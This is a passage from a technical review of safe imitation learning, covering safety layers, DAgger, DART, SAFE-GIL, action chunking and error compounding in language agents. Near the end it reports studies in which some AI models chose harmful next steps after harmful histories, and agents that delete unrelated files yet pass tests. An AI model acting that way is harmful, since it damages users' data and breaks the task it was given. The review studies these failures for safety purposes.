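Adding the layer only after training takes less computation, but it can lead the policy into states it never learned to handle. Geiger and Straehle give an example in which the demonstrator always follows the car in front at a constant distance. The learned policy occasionally drifts too close, but it has learned to recover from there. The added layer blocks this drift and leaves only an action that takes the car onto the hard shoulder. The training data didn't include the shoulder, and the policy stays there for the rest of the drive. If the policy drifts once in 1,000 decisions and a run has 100 decisions, it spends about five of them on the shoulder on average. Without the layer, it would spend an average of about 0.2 decisions away from the demonstrator's position, assuming each detour took two decisions.

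The total imitation cost can provably grow with the square of the horizon when the safety layer is added only after training. If training includes the layer and brings the policy's mix of states and actions close to the demonstrator's, the extra cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. Neither result implies that adding the layer after training causes collisions. The car on the shoulder is safe by the layer's definition, but it would actually be unsafe if stopping there posed a danger that the definition ignores.

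Geiger and Straehle tested this on about 1,500 recorded car trajectories from a German highway data set, using a method that trains the learner in simulation. The policies crashed or left the road in 11 to 13 per cent of runs without a layer and in none with one, whether or not training had included it. Training with the layer brought the cars only slightly closer to the human drivers' paths. The average distance over four seconds was 0.57 to 0.60, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 when the layer was added after training. The quadratic growth in error is a worst case, and it hardly appeared in these short drives. The simulation replayed the other cars from recordings, so they couldn't react to the learner, and it ignored cars behind the learner.

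Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, correct the network's actions during training but not in use. Their method alternates between training the network to copy the demonstrator and pulling its actions towards the nearest safe ones. In simulated racing, the share of runs with a violation fell from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, and laps were no slower. The best result from adding a penalty for violations to the loss was about six times worse. The conditions of their theorem don't hold in the racing task, and no layer catches the remaining violations.

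### Inferring the limits instead of copying the actions

The methods described so far either need someone to specify what is unsafe or treat everything undemonstrated as unsafe. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer the safety rules from demonstrators who all obey them while pursuing different goals. They describe each policy by the average total of each feature over a run, and assume that each rule limits a weighted sum of these averages.

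Suppose we measure two features of driving, the seconds per drive spent speeding and the seconds spent too close to another car, and three safe demonstrators average (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 8). Someone who copied the second demonstrator in half of all drives and the third in the rest would average (2, 4) and obey every rule that both of them obey. Every point in the triangle between the three demonstrators is therefore safe. The point (4, 8) lies outside the triangle, even though each of its numbers occurred in a safe demonstration. A rule might require that twice the first number plus the second is at most 8, which all three demonstrators satisfy but (4, 8) does not.

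The learner then trains by trial and error for a new goal and accepts only policies inside this region. It doesn't need equations of motion, but it needs features that capture the danger, and it needs an environment, usually a simulator, where mistakes in training do no harm. The guarantee covers only averages over runs, so a policy that keeps average tailgating within a limit may still exceed that limit in some drives.

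Lindner and colleagues compared the method with an ideal form of copying, which stores each demonstrator's exact policy and picks the one that scores best on the new goal. In simple grid worlds with limits on visits to certain cells, copying was just as safe and earned just as much reward, even for new goals. Inferring the rules has no advantage over copying when goals and rules are both linear in the features, because some corner of the region is always among the best choices and every corner corresponds to a demonstrator's policy.

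The copied policies broke the limits when the environment changed. They were copied from demonstrators in a grid world where 20 per cent of moves were random, then tested without the randomness, so the same actions led to different cells. The inferred limits still worked because they apply to the features of a run, not to particular actions. The learner could therefore search for new actions that satisfied them.

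In a driving simulation, the demonstrators turned left or right at a junction, and the new task was to go straight. Copying performed poorly because no stored policy went straight, and it became unsafe when the other drivers changed from defensive to aggressive. The inference method stayed safe in both tests. Its search sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car then waited in front of the junction.

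Methods that infer a reward instead of limits did worse. They usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the goal. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some tasks no reward can rule out such violations. If a rule allows a shortcut in only half of all runs, the best permitted policy has to choose at random whether to take it. But for any reward, some best policy makes the same choice every time, and that policy may take the shortcut in every run.

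## What must demonstrations contain for the learner to recover from its own mistakes?

A careful demonstrator rarely gets into trouble, so her recordings contain few recoveries for a learner to copy, and more recordings of the same kind hardly help. Ross and colleagues saw this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space without barriers. They trained a linear policy to copy a person's steering from the game's images. Extra laps of demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls, because most laps were very similar and didn't show how to correct a mistake.

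In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The learned policy often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the program never had to jump. More demonstrations didn't help there either.

The learner lacks the demonstrator's corrections in the states that the learner's own errors lead to. To record them, someone has to bring the system into those states, which can be dangerous.

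### Creating mistakes in software

The safest option is to create the mistakes artificially, as Pomerleau did by shifting ALVINN's camera images. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, did this on a much larger scale at Waymo, a developer of driverless cars. They found that behaviour cloning could not handle complex driving situations even with 30 million examples, so they altered recorded drives to create situations such as collisions and cars leaving the road. Since a learner shouldn't copy a crash, they also added terms to the loss that penalise such events and encourage progress. The resulting policy handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. Part of what it learned about danger came from these terms, which the engineers had to write, rather than from the human drivers.

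A later Waymo paper, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out actions and learns from rewards. The researchers trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding simple rewards reduced failures by more than 38 per cent. Gen-Drive (2024), CarPlanner (2025) and AlphaDrive (2025) also use reinforcement learning.

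### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

Altered recordings contain the mistakes that an engineer thought of, which may differ from those the learner makes. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, instead collects corrections in the states that the learner actually reaches:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The current policy performs the task while the demonstrator records what she would have done in each state. Her answers don't affect the run.
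3. The learner adds these states and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for N rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The bound of uTε on a policy's extra cost requires a low error rate ε on the states that the policy itself visits. To see why DAgger provides this, let π_i be the policy in control in round i, and ℓ_i(π) the error that a policy π would make on the states visited in that round. Then

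$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N.$$

The left side is the average error of the policies on their own states. The first term on the right, ε_N, is the error of the single policy that best fits the states from all the rounds. The remainder γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N, because every new policy has to fit the data from all earlier rounds. At least one of the N policies does no worse than the average, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N, and its extra cost is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N).

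After about uT rounds, the γ_N term in this bound is only a constant. A constant matters little when costs add up over thousands of steps, but it can make a bound on a violation probability useless. A useful bound on that probability therefore takes many more rounds. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. In addition, ε_N is small only if some available policy matches the demonstrator in all the unusual states that earlier policies reached.

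In Super Tux Kart, each round of DAgger added one lap of data, or about 1,000 state-action pairs. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

The kart had to fall off the track for the policy to learn this, which is harmless in a game. A real vehicle could crash, because a partly trained policy would be driving it during data collection. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) tested DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk forward without falling, and the policies it ran during data collection earned over 80 per cent less reward than the demonstrator. Researchers also use DAgger with language agents, where a partly trained policy could run a destructive command.

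The demonstrator can reduce the danger by controlling a random share of the steps, for example half of them in the second round and a quarter in the third. But because the steps are chosen at random, the demonstrator may not be in control when the learner needs help. Labelling is also hard for people, because they have to say how they would steer without seeing the effect of their answers.

### Handing control back to the demonstrator

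Several variants of DAgger return control to the demonstrator when a run starts to go wrong. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second policy to predict when the learner is likely to err. When it predicts an error, this safety policy switches control to the demonstrator without first asking her what she would do. In simulated driving, SafeDAgger needed fewer answers from the demonstrator than DAgger and trained the learner more efficiently.

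The protection depends on the safety policy, a learned predictor that can miss a dangerous state, and on what counts as an error. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that SafeDAgger and similar methods define safety as staying close to the demonstrator's actions, which is different from avoiding a collision. A learner can steer quite differently from the demonstrator in an empty car park without danger, but next to a wall a very small difference may cause a crash.

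EnsembleDAgger trains several policies on the same data and uses the expert's guidance when their outputs disagree. In HG-DAgger, the human expert watches the learner and decides when to take over. She then corrects it by driving normally, which is easier than labelling the learner's driving, but she has to react in time.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

The demonstrator can also stay in control throughout while a computer adds small random errors to her actions. She then has to correct these errors, and the recordings show how she does it. DART, the method of Laskey and colleagues, chooses the noise to resemble the learner's own errors. The researchers collect some demonstrations, train a policy π̂ and measure how it differs from the demonstrator π*:

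$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

The matrix Σ̂ records how large the learner's errors are in each part of the action and which errors occur together. If the learner errs mainly in steering and hardly in braking, the noise will mainly affect steering and hardly affect braking. The researchers scale the noise to the total error they expect from the final policy, collect more demonstrations with this noise added, and train again. When actions are discrete, the noise replaces the demonstrator's action with a random one at the same rate as the learner disagrees with her.

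On the simulated humanoid, DART matched DAgger's final performance in a third of the computing time, and the demonstrator earned only 5 per cent less reward with added noise than without it. In another test, four people taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, 10 without noise and 30 collected with the method under test. The robot cleared a path to the bottle in 79 per cent of attempts with DART and 49 per cent with behaviour cloning. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72 per cent, possibly because the people found it harder to compensate.

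The theory behind DART is weaker than these results. Laskey and colleagues bound the difference between the learner's error on states the disturbed demonstrator visits and its error on states it visits itself. They argue that noise makes this otherwise infinite bound finite, but it can still be too large to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simpler method. The noise has a fixed size σ and no preferred direction, half of the demonstrations are free of it, and the demonstrator doesn't need to see the learner's policy or answer questions about it. Let J be the expected total squared difference between the learner's run and the demonstrator's, in both states and actions, with each step counting for at most 1. Let E be the learner's expected total squared action error on the mixed demonstrations. Then, up to a constant that doesn't depend on T,

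$$J \;\lesssim\; \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E.$$

The system may be unstable on its own, but the demonstrator's closed loop must be incrementally stable, so that the effects of disturbances fade exponentially. The policies and the system must also be smooth, and σ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Under these conditions, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the error can grow exponentially without noise.

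In the two systems with identical demonstrations, adding a little noise to the action u would move x away from zero, and the next recorded action would show the demonstrator's reaction, which the original recordings lack. A learner's errors affect the system through its actions, so noise in the demonstrated actions pushes the system in the same directions as those errors. If the noise can barely move the system in some direction, neither can the learner's errors, so it matters less that the recordings show little about that direction.

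J limits the probability of a safety violation. If the learner's state is ever r or more away from the demonstrator's, where r is at most 1, that run adds at least r² to the total. So if the demonstrator always keeps a margin of r, the violation probability is at most J/r². With a margin of 0.2 metres, J must be no more than 0.0004 to keep this limit at or below 1 per cent.

The recordings must contain the action the demonstrator intended, not the noisy one that the system carried out. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Zhang and colleagues found that copying the noisy actions was catastrophic, while copying the intended ones improved performance. The demonstrations without noise also matter, because noise can shift the average path of a nonlinear system. A policy trained only on noisy runs may then have too little data on the path without noise.

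In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, simple noise with no preferred direction did about as well as DAgger and DART. That seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that such noise performed badly and led to unsafe policies. The size of the noise may explain much of the difference. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for each action component, while Zhang and colleagues describe disturbances of about 0.4 per component as already sizable for actions between −1 and 1. These experiments mostly measured reward, so they don't show how often each method would lead to a safety violation.

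Noise is also not always acceptable during data collection. Zhang and colleagues say it may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. The disk agent has no equivalent of a small push, because a random command might delete the files the engineer is trying to protect.

### Reacting less often

Zhang and colleagues also study action chunking, in which the policy carries out a sequence of predicted actions, or chunk, between observations. This changes only the policy, so the demonstrations can stay the same. The policy can't respond to deviations during a chunk, so it makes fewer corrections. That is better if its corrections make deviations worse, as they did in the examples of Simchowitz and colleagues.

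Suppose deviations shrink by 10 per cent per step on their own, and each reaction by the learned policy doubles them. If the policy reacts at every step, deviations grow by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per step. If it reacts once per ten-step chunk, they change by a factor of 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, per chunk and die out. Chunks must be at least seven steps long for deviations to shrink.

If deviations shrink by a factor ρ per step, the theorem requires a chunk longer than log C / log(1/ρ), where C depends on how strongly the policies react and how much the system can magnify a deviation before it fades. The total squared deviation J is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrator's states, for any horizon. This guarantee requires the policy to carry out the whole chunk, and it does not cover a policy that predicts a long sequence but uses only the first action.

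The main condition is that the system must be incrementally stable without feedback from the policy, which is stricter than the condition for noise. A robot arm with a low-level position controller can meet this condition, but lane keeping doesn't, because a vehicle that starts with a slightly wrong heading and replays fixed steering angles drifts further and further from its lane. The learner's predictions must also come from a policy that would be stable under the learner's own model of the system, even if that model is wrong.

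The experiments largely fit this account. In a simulated task called tool hang, a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved its success rate, while training the policy to predict longer sequences had less effect. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, which has no low-level controller to make it stable.

### How often do deviations shrink in practice?

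The theorem assumes that a single rate of shrinkage holds everywhere. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks from three benchmark suites. At many states, Goyal added a small error to one action and measured how the resulting deviation changed over time. For most tasks, the error was about the size of the trained policy's typical errors. In one version, the robot replayed the remaining actions without feedback. In the other, the learned policy observed the state and replanned at every step.

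For each state, Goyal fitted a constant growth rate λ to the deviation over a window of K steps:

$$\log(\text{deviation after } j \text{ steps}) \approx \text{constant} + \lambda j.$$

He called a state stable if, at this rate, the deviation would at least halve over the window, and unstable if it would at least double. In both cases, the rate also had to be clearly different from zero, given the variation between repeated trials. He classed all other states as unresolved. The table gives the range of results without feedback across tasks and sources of states.

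| Window | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–5.5% | 67–96% | 3–31% |
| 8 steps | 0–6.8% | 14–54% | 40–85% |

Stable states were rare with either window. The share of unstable states depended heavily on the window's length because deviations typically grew fast in the first few steps and then levelled off. A short window covers mainly the growth, while a long one averages it with the flat period that follows.

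The many unresolved states make the result harder to interpret. Most were unresolved because the deviation changed too little, not because the measurement was too noisy. In a task where the robot lifts an object, 78 per cent of the demonstrated states had a rate too close to zero to resolve. A deviation that shrinks by 2 per cent per step would be unresolved, since it falls by only 38 per cent in 24 steps. Such a system could still meet the theorem's condition, though in the example above the chunk would have to last 35 steps instead of seven. But slow shrinkage was not typical, as the median rate over 24 steps was positive in every task and corresponds to total growth of between 15 and 87 per cent.

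Planning again at every step seldom made deviations shrink either. Goyal tested this on the ten of the twelve tasks that had a trained policy. He found only 3 to 88 stable states per task, and hundreds that were not stable. When a deviation grew without feedback, replanning often stopped the clear growth but almost never made the deviation clearly shrink. Goyal suggests that the policies lacked practice in recovery, since most had learned from ordinary demonstrations without disturbances.

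These measurements make it doubtful that stability explains why chunking works. On tool hang, Zhang and colleagues found that longer chunks helped greatly, but Goyal classed 1.4 per cent of the demonstrated states as stable and 31 per cent as unstable. Chunking may therefore work for other reasons, such as matching how human demonstrators commit to a movement for several steps. Alternatively, the theorem's condition may be stricter than necessary, and a deviation that levels off at a small size may be good enough.

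For safety, the final size of the deviation matters more than its growth rate. An arm that ends up a millimetre from its intended path may be harmless even if the deviation doubled several times on the way, but Goyal's labels don't distinguish it from one that ends up ten centimetres away. He added only one error per test, so the results don't show how errors from successive chunks combine. He also didn't measure whether the robot still completed its task.

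### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

Random noise mostly leads to harmless situations, because few directions lead towards an obstacle. Ciftci and colleagues instead choose the disturbance that brings the system closest to failure. For every state x, they first compute V(x), the closest the robot would come to an obstacle if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance within a set limit. If V(x) is zero or less, such a disturbance can force a collision. During data collection, the computer pushes the robot in the direction that lowers V fastest, with a strength that varies randomly from step to step. As in DART, the recordings contain the action the demonstrator intended.

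In the main test, a person flew a small drone past two rows of obstacles. The researchers trained policies on five demonstrations in each of two layouts, then flew each policy five times in four layouts, two of them new. They also tested behaviour cloning with a safety filter, which overrides the policy near states from which a collision would be unavoidable. The table shows the share of flights that ended in a collision.

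| Obstacles in first and second row | Behaviour cloning | With safety filter | SAFE-GIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 and 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 and 3 (new) | 60% | not tested | 0% |
| 2 and 2, closer together (new) | 80% | not tested | 0% |

Behaviour cloning crashed in 11 of 20 flights and SAFE-GIL in none. However, 20 flights without a collision show with 95 per cent confidence only that SAFE-GIL's collision rate in this mix of layouts is below about 14 per cent. The safety filter failed because its simplified model assumed the drone tilts instantly on command. SAFE-GIL used the same kind of model, but only to decide how to disturb the pilot's flight, so errors in the model did less harm.

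Stronger disturbances produced safer policies in two simulations. For a wheeled robot, raising the maximum disturbance from 20 to 60 per cent of the steering limit reduced collisions from 19 to 7 per cent. For an aircraft that taxied by camera, raising it from 10 to 50 per cent reduced the share of runs that left the runway from 66 to 11 per cent. Random noise and DART did not improve safety in either simulation. But the safer policies did the task less well. The aircraft's average squared distance from the centre line rose by almost half.

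SAFE-GIL needs a model of how the system moves and a definition of failure. It also moves some of the risk from the learner to the demonstrator, who has to recover near obstacles while the computer steers towards them. Ciftci and colleagues found that too strong a disturbance can lead to states from which she can't recover, and they suggested using a safety filter during data collection. On a real road, the disturbance could steer a car towards oncoming traffic, so the method is better suited to simulators and small robots.

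### Training recovery without showing it

A developer who knows how the system moves can also encourage recovery without recording any. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, add a penalty to the behaviour-cloning loss:

$$\sum_{(x,u)}\Big[\|u-\pi(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \max\big(0,\operatorname{Re}\sigma_i\big)\Big].$$

The first part compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's action u in each recorded state x. The numbers σ_i are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how a small gap between the current state and a recorded state changes over time. A positive real part means the gap grows in some direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that growth. In the first of the two systems with identical demonstrations, such a penalty would count against the policy that ignores x, even though that policy fits the recordings perfectly.

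The researchers tested Stable-BC on a simulated drone that had to fly past seven obstacles while random noise disturbed its actions. A flight failed if the drone hit an obstacle or a wall. Stable-BC reached a higher success rate with fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning or DART, although its demonstrations contained no disturbances. In a second test, ten people taught a real robot arm to hit an air-hockey puck against the far side of a table. Stable-BC did almost as well with two minutes of demonstrations as with twenty. Behaviour cloning did worse than Stable-BC at two minutes but caught up at twenty, so Stable-BC's penalty seems to help most when data are scarce.

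The penalty makes recovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It applies only near the recorded states, and training may leave some instability if that lets the policy match the demonstrator's actions more closely. Even if gaps shrink at each recorded state taken separately, they can grow along a moving path because the directions in which they shrink may change from one state to the next. When the robot doesn't know how its surroundings will react, as with the puck, Mehta and colleagues can only bound its deviation by a quantity that grows exponentially with time.

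Returning to the demonstrated path is not always safe either. If a gust carries the drone to the other side of an obstacle, the direct way back leads through the obstacle. A demonstrator would fly around it, but the policy can learn this only if someone records such a detour or the training includes a description of the danger.

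## Do mistakes compound in language agents trained on expert transcripts?

The bounds for discrete actions apply to language agents, and none of them grows exponentially with the horizon. But they guarantee low risk only if the learned policy can match its demonstrator closely, which a small model trained on a larger one's transcripts may be unable to do. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that in this case the error can grow with the length of the run. They leave open whether a learner that can question the demonstrator could avoid this. Some tool calls also can't be undone, even by the demonstrator.

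### The argument from a fixed error rate

A popular argument holds that language models are bound to fail at long outputs. If each token is wrong with probability 1 per cent, an output of 100 tokens is entirely correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and an output of 1,000 tokens almost never is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how many steps H a model can complete with probability s if each step succeeds with probability p:

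$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99 per cent per-step accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9 per cent has an even chance of completing 693. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer runs. GPT-5, when allowed to reason before answering, added up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy, which by this formula is about one error in 10,000 additions.

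The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects an error. If errors are not independent, an average error rate of 1 per cent per token is compatible with almost any share of correct 100-token outputs. The share is 99 per cent if one output in 100 is wrong at every token and the rest are perfect, and zero if every output contains exactly one error.

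*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that tokens differ in difficulty. It assigns a higher error rate to k key tokens, on which the coherence of the whole text depends, than to the other n − k:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1 per cent, while the rest have a rate of one in 100,000. About 90 per cent of outputs are then correct. But this formula still multiplies probabilities as if errors were independent, so an output ten times as long, with ten times as many key tokens, is correct only about 33 per cent of the time. The objection is strongest if key tokens become rarer as outputs get longer.

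Self-correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.5 per step. It then spends about 2 per cent of its steps off track, however long the run. Without recovery, it would be off track by step 100 in 63 per cent of runs.

However, recovery can't undo a violation. If each command has an independent one in 10,000 chance of destroying a needed file, a run of 1,000 commands has a 9.5 per cent chance of destroying at least one. So the agent has to notice its mistake before it runs the command. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that models which check their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and can make it worse.

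### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary in which each word stood for a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't make later turns wrong. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

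To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, which they attribute to the length of the context. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that models trained to predict likely continuations continue an error-filled transcript with more errors.

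*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes such an effect with a simple recurrence. Let q̄ be the error probability after a clean history, and suppose each earlier error adds c to it. The error probability at step t is then

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j = \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. For q̄ = 0.001 and c = 0.02, the error probability rises to about 0.007 by step 100, and the expected number of errors over 100 steps is 0.31 instead of 0.1. The probability of at least one error is still just under 10 per cent, because the first error in a run always follows an error-free history. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't raise the limit eT on the probability of a violation. It matters in runs that already contain a harmless slip, which may be nearly all runs in long tasks, because the slip makes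 a later harmful one more likely.

When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, errors in the history no longer lowered their accuracy. But reasoning doesn't always protect a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions, which the models had to check before writing their own. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65 to 41 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, though GPT-5 lost about six points on two other problem sets. Telling models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The two Qwen3 results may differ because a failed attempt at the same problem misleads a model more than a wrong answer to an earlier question.

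Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a wrong answer in the conversation. Performance fell by 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding. The model had already failed each coding problem once, so the drop may be smaller on typical problems.

An overall error rate can hide which part of a task fails. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger without reasoning in 20 runs of 400 steps. The model numbered the records correctly at every step, but its error rate in recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2 per cent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 per cent in the last 200. When Serval added ten to the record number in the model's history, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct number before each message,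 it returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

A developer might likewise repeat the list of protected folders before each command. But extra text can also cause errors. When Serval repeated the rules of the task before every step, the model made recognition errors in every run within 25 steps. Irrelevant text before each step made it lose count in all 20 runs.

Agents that use real tools show a similar pattern. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on tasks such as editing files and managing calendars. Lee counted a tool call as unusual if most successful runs of that task did not use the tool. The next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual after an unusual call than after a usual one. This is weaker evidence than a controlled change to the history would give, because a difficult stretch of a task could cause several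 unusual calls in a row. An unusual call also isn't necessarily a mistake.

A safety version of these experiments would measure how much earlier mistakes raise the probability of a harmful action. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) comes closest. Each of its 100 scenarios begins with three harmful actions, such as paying for a leaked exam, and the model then chooses between two safe and two harmful next steps. With a neutral prompt and reasoning turned off where possible, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 48 per cent of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 76 per cent, though Gemini's rate fell to 47 per cent when the options appeared in other orders.

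These percentages can't show how much the history contributed, because the comparison with harmless histories used a different prompt, which told models to stay consistent with their earlier actions. With that prompt, Gemini chose a harmful step in 4 per cent of scenarios after three safe actions, and in 100 per cent when one of the three was harmful. The four models that had never chosen a harmful step under the neutral prompt did so in 91 to 98 per cent of scenarios when given the consistency prompt and a history of three harmful actions.

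### Letting the learner start and the demonstrator finish

If mistakes in the history change what a model does next, a learner also needs demonstrations that begin from its own mistakes. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a learner's histories drift from those of its demonstrator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in software repair. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten problems and converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers representing its content. The distance between the learner's histories and the demonstrator's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly.

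To produce on-policy expert corrections, the researchers have the learner start a task and the demonstrator take over at a random turn, usually within the first 30, and finish it. The demonstrator's context includes the learner's turns, with no indication that another model wrote them. The researchers keep the run only if the repaired program passes all its tests. They train the learner only on the demonstrator's turns, so the learner's mistakes appear as context but not as examples to copy.

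They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A learner with 32 billion parameters solved 36.0 per cent of the problems after training on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations, and 40.0 per cent after training on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations plus 961 corrected runs. When the training also included the learner's turns, it solved 31.8 per cent, close to the 31.2 per cent it solved before any of this training.

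In some runs that passed the tests, the agent had read the same files over and over, and keeping those runs in the training data lowered the success rate to 36.4 per cent. The researchers removed them with a rule that counts repeated actions. A run that deletes an unrelated file and then passes the tests would not be caught by this rule. A safety version of the method would therefore have to check every action, both when selecting training runs and when testing the learner.

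### Mixing learner and demonstrator turn by turn

Li and colleagues adapt DAgger to language agents by choosing at random whether the demonstrator or the learner acts in each turn. The demonstrator acts with probability β_i in training round i, and they reduce β_i towards zero over the rounds. As in the original method, the learner trains on the demonstrator's answers in every state, whoever acts.

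This introduces the learner's mistakes gradually. When β_i is 0.5, the learner acts in half of all turns but has only a 1 in 32 chance of controlling any particular five turns in a row. A weak learner that acted alone from the start would often get stuck early, leaving the demonstrator to give answers for hopeless situations.

The demonstrator was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the learners had 4 and 8 billion. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems they solved. In on-policy distillation, the learner acts alone and trains to match the demonstrator's token probabilities in the states the learner reaches.

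| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, demonstrator finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 problems.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the learner still resembled its demonstrator when it acted alone. On 100 problems, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token in the states the 4B learner reached, using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

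$$\sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(a\mid s)}.$$

This is zero when the probabilities agree and large when the learner assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the demonstrator. During supervised fine-tuning, the average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, so further training on the demonstrator's runs made the learner less like the demonstrator in the states the learner reached. With turn-by-turn mixing, the average stayed near 0.10.

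Even that is far too high for the bound on whole runs to be useful. The per-token divergences add up, so a run in which the learner writes 2,000 tokens has a total divergence of about 200. If the demonstrator never commits a violation, this total is an upper limit on the learner's violation probability, and it is informative only below 1. Much of the divergence may come from harmless differences in wording, so a safety version would measure it separately for commands that can do damage, such as deletions.

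*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a learner on repairs of its own worst drafts. The learner drafts several programs for testing a computer chip design, a simulator measures how much of the design each one exercises, and the demonstrator repairs the weakest draft. Later stages also use the learner's own repairs. The 4B learner passed 69.2 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, 5.3 points more than its demonstrator. When a learner outperforms its demonstrator in this way, the demonstrator's safety record is weaker evidence about the learner, because the simulator's scores have also shaped the learner's behaviour.

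The 30B demonstrator passed more often when it saw only the latest draft and the simulator's response (63.9 per cent) than when it saw all earlier attempts (59.5 per cent). This fits the evidence on self-conditioning, though the shorter context may also have helped.

### Adding disturbances to the transcripts

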